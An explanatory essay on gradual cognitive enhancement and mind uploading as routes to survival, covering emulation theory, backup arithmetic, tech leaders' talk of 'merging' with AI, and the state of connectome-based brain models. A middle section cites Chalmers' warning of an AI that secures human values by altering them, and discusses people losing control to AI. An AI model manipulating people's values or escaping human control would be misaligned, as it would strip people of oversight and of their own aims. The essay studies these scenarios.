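# Gradual Cognitive Enhancement and Mind Uploading as Ways to Survive: What Could Be Lost, and Whether to Try Them on a Small Scale First

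## What are gradual enhancement and mind uploading?

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's memory, reasoning or other mental abilities beyond what they would otherwise be. Mild forms of it are ancient. Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer, which nobody has yet done and which may not be possible. The two are often discussed together because enhancement can gradually become uploading. Someone who replaces their brain with artificial parts, one small piece at a time, may end up with no biological brain. Some people see either one as a way to escape death or to keep up with machines that outthink us.

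### From notebooks to new brains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Smart Policy*, defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying the mind's core capacities by improving the systems that process information, inside or outside the head. This definition includes notebooks and coffee. More drastic forms include stimulant drugs, genetic changes, and electrodes that pass signals between the brain and a computer. Surgeons have so far implanted such electrodes mainly to restore movement or speech lost to illness, but the same technology could in principle give people abilities that no human has ever had.

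AI systems that work closely with one person belong on the same range. An assistant that stores years of someone's letters, keeps their notes and drafts replies in their style already does some of the remembering and composing that their brain used to do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University, considers the possibility that more and more of the person might come to reside in outside software, until the brain no longer mattered much to the whole. It describes the feasibility of this as ill-defined and calls the resulting beings posthuman, meaning enhanced so far that they are no longer clearly human by present standards.

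In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that the ape-ancestor who first picked up a stone was already adding a foreign substance to its body, and that clothes and spectacles continued the process. These all stay outside living tissue, and he considered putting foreign parts inside it the decisive step. Radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond those of any human so far, goes beyond this step, as does replacing the brain, first in parts and then entirely.

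### What an upload would have to be

Whole brain emulation, the technical name for the usual route to mind uploading, means creating a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings. The model is called an emulation, or upload. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from a simulation, which only matches outward results. In their formal definition, a system's state x changes by a rule f in response to an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces an output g(x(t)). A model with state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if the same inputs, from a matching start, yield the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system only if F and f are the same rule once the model's states are matched one-to-one with the system's.

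Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, show why this distinction matters with the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's voice and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. By this standard, the AI assistant described above is at best a simulation of its user, however well it imitates them.

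The strict definition is too demanding for any model of a brain, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. They also need the brain to have what they call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer events make no separate difference, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents inside a chip. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

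A fully successful upload would be a functional isomorph of the brain, meaning a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the brain's parts, whatever they are made of.

### Three procedures

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms of uploading and gives each a concrete procedure.

In destructive uploading, the original brain does not survive. Technicians freeze it and cut it into thin slices, a method called serial sectioning. They record where the neurons lie in each slice and how they connect, then load this data into a computer model that also contains an accurate account of how neurons behave.

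In gradual uploading, artificial parts take over the brain's work while the person goes on living. The most discussed procedure is nanotransfer. A tiny device, perhaps a robot, enters the brain and attaches itself to one neuron. It records the neuron's connections and adjusts itself until it can reproduce the neuron's behaviour. It then takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to an external computer. The device moves on to the next neuron and repeats the process until every original neuron has been replaced.

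Nondestructive uploading leaves the original alive. It would take something like a functional MRI scanner, which images brain activity, but precise enough to record the activity of single neurons and the synapses that connect them. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, though he noted that imaging was improving fast. If it worked, the person would walk out of the scanner while an upload started up elsewhere. A case like this, in which one person has two or more continuers, is called branching.

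These types of uploading overlap. Gradual uploading also destroys the brain, but piece by piece, and Chalmers notes that nanotransfer could in principle be nondestructive. An upload might start at once or later, as when someone arranges brain preservation, which means chemically fixing or cooling the brain at death so that its structure lasts. Chalmers adds a more remote possibility, reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI would rebuild a mind from records such as brain scans, video and the person's own writings.

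The first people able to upload their minds may have only the destructive kind available, which Chalmers would hesitate to undergo. He calls gradual uploading the safest form, but reports a wide expectation that destructive uploading will be feasible first. Sandberg and Bostrom explain why. A device that replaces neurons in a living person has to scan tissue that moves and changes, while connecting seamlessly to the rest of the brain. The same device could be used to scan a brain by taking it apart, which is easier.

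### Bernal, Moravec and the Oxford roadmap

Bernal told his version as a fable. Medicine has raised the average life to perhaps 120 years, and people still die. Then an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between his body and his life. He gives up the body, and surgeons supply his brain with fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments. In time this becomes the normal culmination of life. A person spends sixty to 120 years in the flesh, on dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergoes a long and unpleasant conversion that Bernal compares to the chrysalis stage of an insect. The result is a brain floating in fluid inside a short rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion, and whatever eyes and limbs the work requires.

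This would put off death for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. To survive longer, brains would have to link up, so that each added its memories to a shared store before it died. Synthetic parts would also replace brain cells one by one, which Bernal believed would not break the continuity of consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of mind emulation to that passage.

Bernal did not expect everyone to go along. He imagined that a class of technicians and experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would alter itself and so become divided from everyone else. The majority, prosperous and at peace, would be content to leave these useful fanatics alone, and if it ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. The altered might then reduce the others' numbers in self-defence, or move into space and leave the earth as a "human zoo" whose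 inhabitants do not know that they are in one. Bernal guessed that this scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance. He recognised that science has to recruit talent from the whole population and that scientists feel themselves part of humanity, but he expected both of these restraints to weaken with time. His route also included a proletarian dictatorship in which scientific institutions gradually became the government. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice from December 1929, called the essay "briskly dogmatic and provocative", which seems fair.

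Nearly sixty years later the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed replacing the brain itself with a program. He described the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Moravec (1989) adapted the book into an article in *After Life* that includes its best-known scene. You lie awake on an operating table with your skull numbed and open. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic machinery on the surface of your brain, scans the top layer and writes a program that models it. The two of you compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue, and the surgeon tunes the program until they nearly match. While you hold down a button, the program's output overrides the tissue's, and you should feel no difference. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and moves to the next layer. At the end your skull is empty, your old body dies, and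 you open your eyes in a new one.

Moravec also described life after the operation. The program could run a thousand times faster than the brain had, and keeping copies on tape in enough places would make permanent death very unlikely. You would soon be bored at that speed, so one of the first things you would change about yourself is how quickly you get bored. You would enlarge your memory, then trade memories with others, until most of what you remembered had happened to someone else. He accepted that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, found the operation horrific and distrusted the button. He suggested that a patient might gradually lose awareness while becoming less able to notice the loss.

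Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, treats mind uploading as an engineering problem. Its central hypothesis is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they had a full enough inventory of its parts and connections and knew the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The work would then consist of scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model and running the model.

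The roadmap also sets out levels of success, from a list of the brain's parts, through a model that behaves like a typical human brain, to one that behaves like a particular person's. The top level has three further achievements: a model that can fill a human social role such as a job, a "mind emulation" with the same kind of experience as the original, and a "personal identity emulation" that really continues the original person. The roadmap doesn't examine these three because researchers understand them poorly and have no good way to test for them, though someone hoping to survive would care about them most.

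### Surviving as what?

The claim that uploading would let us survive can mean that a particular person would not die. It can also mean that humans would keep a place in a world of superhuman AI, rather than dying out, living apart from the machines or living among them as inferiors. Moravec combined these two meanings. He wrote that a long life loses much of its point if we spend it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he presented mind transfer as the answer to the "annoying certainty" that such machines will overtake us.

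Surviving death and keeping up with intelligent machines are separate goals, and either can be achieved without the other. Reviving a stored copy of your mind in a thousand years, no smarter than before, would let you survive death but wouldn't help you keep up with machines. Enhanced people might keep up with machines and still die at ninety. Speed and added ability matter a great deal for keeping up but hardly at all for surviving death. Chalmers thinks that matching nonbiological systems will probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely, which is a far stronger requirement than staying alive.

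"Will I survive?" covers more than one question. Chalmers distinguishes two: whether the upload will be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it, and whether it will be you. A perfect duplicate of you could be conscious without being you, so a yes to the first question does not settle the second. Many philosophers answer the second by looking for psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at different times, with each state caused by earlier ones. Others require the living brain or body to carry on. Even if the answer to both questions is yes, a third is whether the life that follows is still worth having. Someone could wake in the new body, conscious and still the same person, and after a few self-chosen edits no longer care about the people and pursuits they had wanted to live for.

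Value loss is the disappearance of valuable things from human life, whether or not the people who have changed notice or mind. Bernal explained why they might not mind: "becoming different we desire something new". Lock-in means that an early choice has become very hard or impossible to reverse, as it would be for Bernal's contented majority by the time they noticed the change. In a small-scale trial, a few people or one community adopt a technology first, while everyone else stays free to refuse it until the results are in.

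## Why do some people expect them to save us from death?

Advocates of uploading often begin by comparing a brain with a computer file. Set out step by step, their case is:

1. Your mind depends on how your brain is organised, and a good enough scan could record that organisation as information.
2. Living brains decay, and nobody can make a spare.
3. Computers can check stored information for errors, repair it and copy it as often as their owners like.
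4. An emulation built from the record would be conscious, and it would be you.

If all four hold, someone who uploads could escape most of what kills people now. The fourth is the hardest to establish, and philosophers dispute both halves of it. If it does hold, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much longer that person would live.

### From 40 years to 1,400

If your chance of dying is a constant h each year, your chance of still being alive after n years is (1 − h)^n. Your expected remaining life is the sum of these chances for every n from zero upwards, which is 1/h years. Halving the yearly risk therefore doubles your expected remaining life.

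Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this formula while working out how long people should wait before launching superhuman AI. Each year about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk at 0.0007, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, compared with his estimate of 40 years today. Half the population would be dead after about 990 years, while a few people would live for many thousands of years. Nobody alive today can expect this, because the risk of death rises steeply with age.

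Bostrom gets this figure by assuming only treatments that keep a biological body young, without any uploading. Someone content with a thousand years therefore has good reason to hope for better medicine and little reason to give up their brain. Uploading matters more for the deaths these treatments wouldn't prevent. Most people who die in their early twenties, for example, die from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom mentions uploading with periodic backup copies as a more radical possibility that could make lives vastly longer. It also appeals to people who expect to die before the medicine arrives, since their brains could be preserved until uploading is possible.

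### What backups can and cannot do

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how much copying could improve someone's chance of survival. If each of N copies has a chance µ of being lost in a given period, the copies fail independently, and someone quickly replaces each lost copy from a surviving one, then the chance of losing them all in the same period is µ^N. With a yearly risk of 0.0007 per copy, that chance falls very fast as N grows.

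Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose, for illustration, that there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that destroys every copy at once. Extra copies don't reduce that risk, so expected life can't exceed 10,000 years however many there are.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all, if independent | Expected life | Expected life with the shared risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
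| 1 | 7 in 10,000 | 1,400 years | 1,250 years |
| 2 | about 1 in 2 million | 2 million years | 9,950 years |
| 3 | about 1 in 3 billion | 2.9 billion years | 10,000 years |

Even if copies fail independently, any fixed number of them will eventually fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that copies have a chance of lasting forever only if their number keeps growing, but that it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. If each copy had a yearly risk of 0.0007, you could start with three and add one each time the elapsed time grew a thousandfold, making the fourth after a thousand years and the fifth after a million. The chance of ever losing them all would be about one in a million.

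They didn't expect anyone to achieve this. They called independence a very hard problem in practice and thought that shared risks would become the main danger. The copies might all orbit the same unstable star, or a large collection of them might attract terrorists. The system that notices and replaces missing copies might break down. Several independent systems could guard against such a breakdown, but not against every outside event. Eventually, matter itself may become too unstable to store anything.

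The more likely shared causes are ordinary ones. A stored mind needs electricity, replacement hardware and somebody to pay for both. If the host company goes bankrupt, a government orders a deletion, or the only person with the encryption key dies, ten copies in ten countries could all become useless in the same week. Rosenthal (2010), writing about digital preservation, questioned the common belief that data is safe with a few backups and occasional verification of checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed).

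The philosopher Torres (2026) attacks the whole project of digital immortality in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, yet grants that uploads would never age "because software is immortal". That seems too generous, since software lasts only as long as people maintain it. Torres's question about who will own the computers is more useful, because the owner's decisions would make up a large part of h. An upload might stop running if the owner of its computers went bankrupt, whereas a biological person would survive the failure of their bank.

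A person restored from a month-old backup would lose that month's memories. Anyone who doubts that a copy is the same person will also doubt that the restoration saved anybody.

### Keeping up with the machines

A second argument for changing ourselves concerns our status relative to other minds. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans once AI surpasses them. The first is extinction. The second is isolation, in which we have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. The third is inferiority, in which we share a world with them as lesser beings. The fourth is integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves, either by enhancing our brains or by emulating them and then enhancing the emulations.

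He prefers integration because he sees problems with each of the other options. Isolation would cut us off, culturally and technologically, from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because artificial systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and it could make our lives matter much less. He allows that inferiority might be more bearable if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

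Chalmers's ranking is about what would be good for us. He is less sure what would be best overall, and can imagine someone deciding that it would be better to create a superior species than to improve our own. The ranking also doesn't show that integration will be an option. Enhanced or emulated humans might have been the first superhuman minds, but he thought other kinds of AI research could well produce such minds sooner, and that research has since moved far ahead of brain emulation. Integration would now probably have to come after superhuman AI, perhaps because someone had designed the machines to value our enhancement. In that case, humans could stop being inferior to the machines only if the machines had been designed correctly.

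### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman on merging

Several well-known people in technology expect something like integration, which they usually call merging, or "the merge". According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Torres quotes him as saying that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If enough people believe a prediction like that, it puts pressure on them to enhance.

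Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces. In January 2024 a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralysed from the neck down. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking. Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, reports that Musk sees this as a sign that humans and machines will become one. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports a remark circulating on social media in which Musk "reportedly" promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" in June. The implants he described in October 2026 were medical. Priyadarshini's *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (2026) lists two, Telepathy for paralysis and Blindsight for blindness.

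Musk has also long warned that humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he recast the warning. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he remains worried about AI safety. That kind of success doesn't seem to require anyone to merge with machines.

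Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made the fullest argument of the three. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that "the full-on-crazy version" of merging with AI was uploading our brains into the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." Torres, who quotes the interview, reports that Altman has also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. In a 2017 blog post, quoted at length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that everyone would be better off on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". He thought a merge could begin with something as mild as people becoming close friends with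 a chatbot. In June 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported.

By then companies were forming around the idea. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced the company's backing for a laboratory that wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, using interfaces that exchange far more data with the brain than present ones. The first funding round came to about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, so he has a stake both in the machines that might overtake people and in a product meant to help people keep up. In July Bashkansky, an OpenAI researcher, left for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky's *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) predicts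 that AI will stop being a coworker you "desperately try to keep up with" and become an extension of yourself.

In his most recent statements, Altman has put more weight on restraint. In a New York Times interview on 18 November 2026, he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they left open where the first limit should be and who would check that laboratories obey it.

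Chalmers's four options leave out this alternative, in which people hold the machines back. People could do this and still merge with AI. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". He didn't mention implants, and ordinary tools or education might count. But if the limit is a ratio, anything that enhances people also permits stronger AI, so enhancement would not narrow the gap. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the technology newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the limits it considers would need unprecedented surveillance and coercion, that humanity will probably "roll the dice" instead, and that people will then need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

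None of the devices now in use or planned for the next few years makes anyone better at reasoning. They let a person give instructions to a computer more quickly. That would help someone who already knows what to ask for, but it is far from integration in Chalmers's sense.

### Would a merged mind keep human values?

The third argument is that merging would carry our values into the future. The most capable minds will probably decide what happens. Engineers who build such a mind from scratch have to give it values by programming or training, and they may get them wrong. A mind that grows out of a human one already has human values, and supporters hope that if it grows in small enough steps, it will still have them when it is superhuman.

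Chalmers supports part of this. He expects emulated or enhanced humans to share the basic values of the people they came from, including their faults, which we at least understand. Small gaps in a powerful system's values matter a great deal. He would not expect humans to survive in the long run if, for example, the system prized scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. He also notes that this inheritance of values could fail, because emulations might come to care more about preserving emulations than the rest of us do, or designers might alter an emulation's values after starting it up. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds comfort in a more popular form of the idea, in which an AI that is part of us would have motives tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them.

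But an AI joined to a living brain can keep growing while the brain stays as it is. If each begins by doing half the thinking and the machine's capacity doubles every year, the brain will do about a thousandth of the thinking after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. In Bashkansky's cheerful picture of a working day in 2027, machines already do much of the work. The researcher glances at some plots and feels confused by the labels, and the software turns the confusion into an instruction. Other AI agents relabel the plots, rewrite the text and prepare the slides. While the researcher makes coffee and thinks vaguely about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate, the agents decide which chart to update for the lunch.

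A person could stay in charge of a merged mind even if the machine did most of the thinking, just as a driver chooses the road while the engine does most of the work. But the driver's control depends on the wheels turning when the steering wheel does, and a merged mind would similarly depend on the machine correctly interpreting what the person wants. OpenAI expects Merge Labs' interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Engineers face the same problem of interpretation with a separate AI, and if they solve it there, people don't need to merge to keep AI acting on human values. A direct connection to the brain doesn't solve the problem, and could make it worse, because a device that can send signals into the brain could also change what the person wants. Chalmers warns of an AI that ensures the fulfilment of our values by changing them. Strad asks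 whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it, and leaves the question open.

An emulation starts in a better position because it is a fast copy of a human mind and already has that mind's values. The difficulty comes later, if it has to add AI components to keep up with systems that have no human part. Adding them slowly lets it check more carefully how each one changes it, but also makes it fall further behind.

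## How close is any of this to being possible?

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists published in 1986. At the current pace, a human emulation is probably decades away. Surgeons have put electrodes and lab-grown cells into human brains, but only to restore or support what illness had damaged. Companies offer to preserve people's brains at death, but nobody knows whether revival will ever be possible.

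### What a brain emulation needs

Researchers have to record what neurons do in a living brain, map how those neurons connect, and build a computer model that fits both sets of data. The mapping happens after death. Technicians cut the chemically fixed brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The wiring diagram this produces is called a connectome.

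Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", the lowest standard a model must meet to count as an emulation. They grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons, the variety of cell types, how connections change with experience, the detail inside each neuron, the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave, and timing. The scales run from a small circuit of identical units with invented, unchanging wiring to a complete and verified connectome with many cell types and connections that grow and disappear as they do in life. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. Researchers would still have to compare a model that meets the minimum with the living animal to find out whether it is accurate. None of the models they reviewed scores highly on every scale, and some features appear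 in no model.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published its own account of the field. Together the two give this picture:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | About 50% | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
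| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Pieces of cortex, up to 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Crude full-scale tests of computer capacity |

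In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000.

Recording the brain's activity is further behind than mapping its structure, and will probably stay behind. Calcium imaging, the recording method with the widest coverage, films neurons that glow when active, usually at between one and 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch many of their individual signals. It also requires a living animal with its head held still, whereas a preserved brain can be imaged for as long as necessary, and light does not get far into a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study worms, fish and flies until they can predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply those predictions to mammals. The plan for a human emulation depends on such predictions, which nobody can yet make reliably.

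The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a zebrafish and a fly, and "likely a few decades" for a human. These estimates are not independent of the 2025 report, which Allen Institute investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in money and staff might shorten the wait considerably.

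### Models that cannot learn

Most models built from a connectome use a simplified neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage V, which input pushes up or down and which otherwise leaks back to its resting level V₀:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The input I to neuron i comes from the neurons connected to it:

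I_i = g × (A_i1 s_1 + A_i2 s_2 + ...)

Here s_j is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise, A_ij is the number of connections from j to i (negative if j inhibits its neighbours), and g is a single constant for the whole brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues used this method in 2024 to model a fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same properties, found g by trial and error, and took nearly everything else from the connectome. The method is crude, but the model still predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

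But the numbers in A never change. Sensory input changes the model's voltages, which leak away in a fraction of a second. Activity may circulate for a little longer, but once it dies down the model is exactly as it was before. In a living brain, firing changes the connections that A represents. They strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days some disappear and new ones grow. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most think long-term memory depends on it.

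A human emulation with fixed connections might remember its childhood, because those connections would already store the memories. It might hold a sensible conversation for a minute or two, but would then forget it permanently. It could never get to know a grandchild born after the scan. Some people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for storing new memories, have roughly this condition.

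Programmers can easily add a learning rule to an emulation, but finding the right one is much harder. How a connection between neurons changes depends on proteins, hormones and sleep, and even small interventions can disrupt the process. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, for example, impair memory formation in people who can otherwise think and talk. An emulation with a slightly wrong rule could pass every test on its first day and gradually become a different person. A single scan doesn't reveal the rule, because researchers need to see a connection before and after it changes. The methods detailed enough to show every connection destroy the tissue, so it can't be scanned again.

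Flies make this problem look smaller than it is. Mineault points out that their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and accounts for most of what their brains do, whereas learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. A generic fly brain may therefore be a decent model of any fly, but a generic human brain would preserve nobody, because someone who wants to survive cares about the wiring that differs between people.

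### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, said in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), who runs the company, described in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* how it had connected a model like Shiu's to a simulated fly body. He reported "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what the figure measured. He acknowledged that the scan had not covered the body, so the company could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles and had to guess at the link. He also acknowledged that the model had no plasticity, so the fly could not form long-term memories.

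Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk. They used deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for movements that work. A worm has no legs, so if its wiring can walk a fly's body after enough training, walking is weak evidence that a model's wiring is right. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, thought any random network joined to the body this way might do the same. Nobody could check Eon's version because the company had not published the details. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

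Some of Eon's own advisers were unhappy. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. The critics seem right about the claim, because Eon assembled its fly from three published datasets, so it could not have been the continuation of any one insect even if every part had worked. The company also wants to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, a plan that *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls "ambitious". A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and researchers have mapped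 a five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

The available brain maps have improved since then. In September Janelia released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings, which the map behind Eon's model lacked. Hobbyists soon produced demonstrations of it playing Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not really run from sensation through the brain to movement. The developer of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it could play only the one song it had learned.

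### What would a human brain cost?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are also much larger than a fish's and harder to trace, so $8.6 trillion may well be too low for present methods. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in four decades, and it would have to fall nearly ten-thousandfold more, to about one cent, to map a human brain for $1 billion.

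Newer microscopes could change this. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue to many times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can show single connections. One leading system took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one in a year at that speed would take about 900,000 microscopes. Other light microscopes record more than 50 times faster, though too coarsely to follow every connection. If engineers combined that speed with the necessary sharpness, 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year, and at roughly $200,000 each they would cost about $3 billion. The gap between $3 billion and $8.6 trillion suggests that the eventual price is very uncertain.

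The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or two to three billion ordinary one-terabyte drives. Compression by a factor of 128, which AI-based methods have achieved on smaller samples, would reduce this to about 20 million drives. The finished model would be far smaller than the images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on how much detail the model includes. If human neurons needed the same amount, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The largest AI chips held 288 gigabytes when they wrote, so one person would need about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. Renting them at $2 an hour each, a low price for such chips, would cost roughly $80 million to $160 million a year. That is a lot to expect others to keep paying for someone who hopes to live digitally for many centuries, though computing has long been getting cheaper.

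Speed is also a problem. In 2024 researchers ran 86 billion highly simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and each simulated second took about two minutes. A person running at that rate would experience about eight months in 80 years. The delay comes mostly from moving signals between chips and in and out of memory, so faster processors alone won't remove it. The mind Moravec described, which runs a thousand times faster than a brain, would need quite different hardware.

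### Implants and replacement tissue

Of these technologies, brain-computer interfaces have advanced furthest in people. They can move cursors and now produce speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had largely lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The team placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and software turned his attempts to talk into words with about 97 per cent accuracy. David Brandman, a neurosurgeon who helped lead the team, has since won a federal grant to develop an implant for people who lost their speech to a stroke, according to UC Davis Health's *Neurosurgeon David Brandman wins 2026 NIH Director’s New Innovator Award* (2026).

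Memory prostheses are at an earlier stage. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a test in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. A computer identified the firing patterns that occurred when a patient successfully remembered a picture, and later stimulated the hippocampus to reproduce them. Recall improved by about a third. The device helped the patients' own tissue store memories but held none itself, and no one has replaced any part of a person's memory system with a machine.

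Gradual uploading would need a device for every neuron. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. More electrodes would help with speech and movement, but electrodes only record from neurons or stimulate them. An artificial neuron would have to take over all of a cell's work, including its learning, and no laboratory has anything close to that.

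The biologist Jean Hébert proposes to replace ageing brain tissue with young tissue grown from stem cells. Surgeons would remove a small piece of the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and reasoning, and fill the gap with the new tissue. Once it had joined the surrounding circuits, they would replace the next piece. The plan relies on the brain's ability to reorganise. Around slow-growing tumours, for instance, functions sometimes shift to neighbouring areas. In 2024 Hébert joined ARPA-H, an American agency that funds high-risk medical research, to pursue the idea. So far, surgeons have transplanted only small numbers of lab-grown cells into people's brains, for instance to supply the chemical dopamine in people with Parkinson's disease or to calm seizures in people with epilepsy. They have not rebuilt any part of a person's neocortex.

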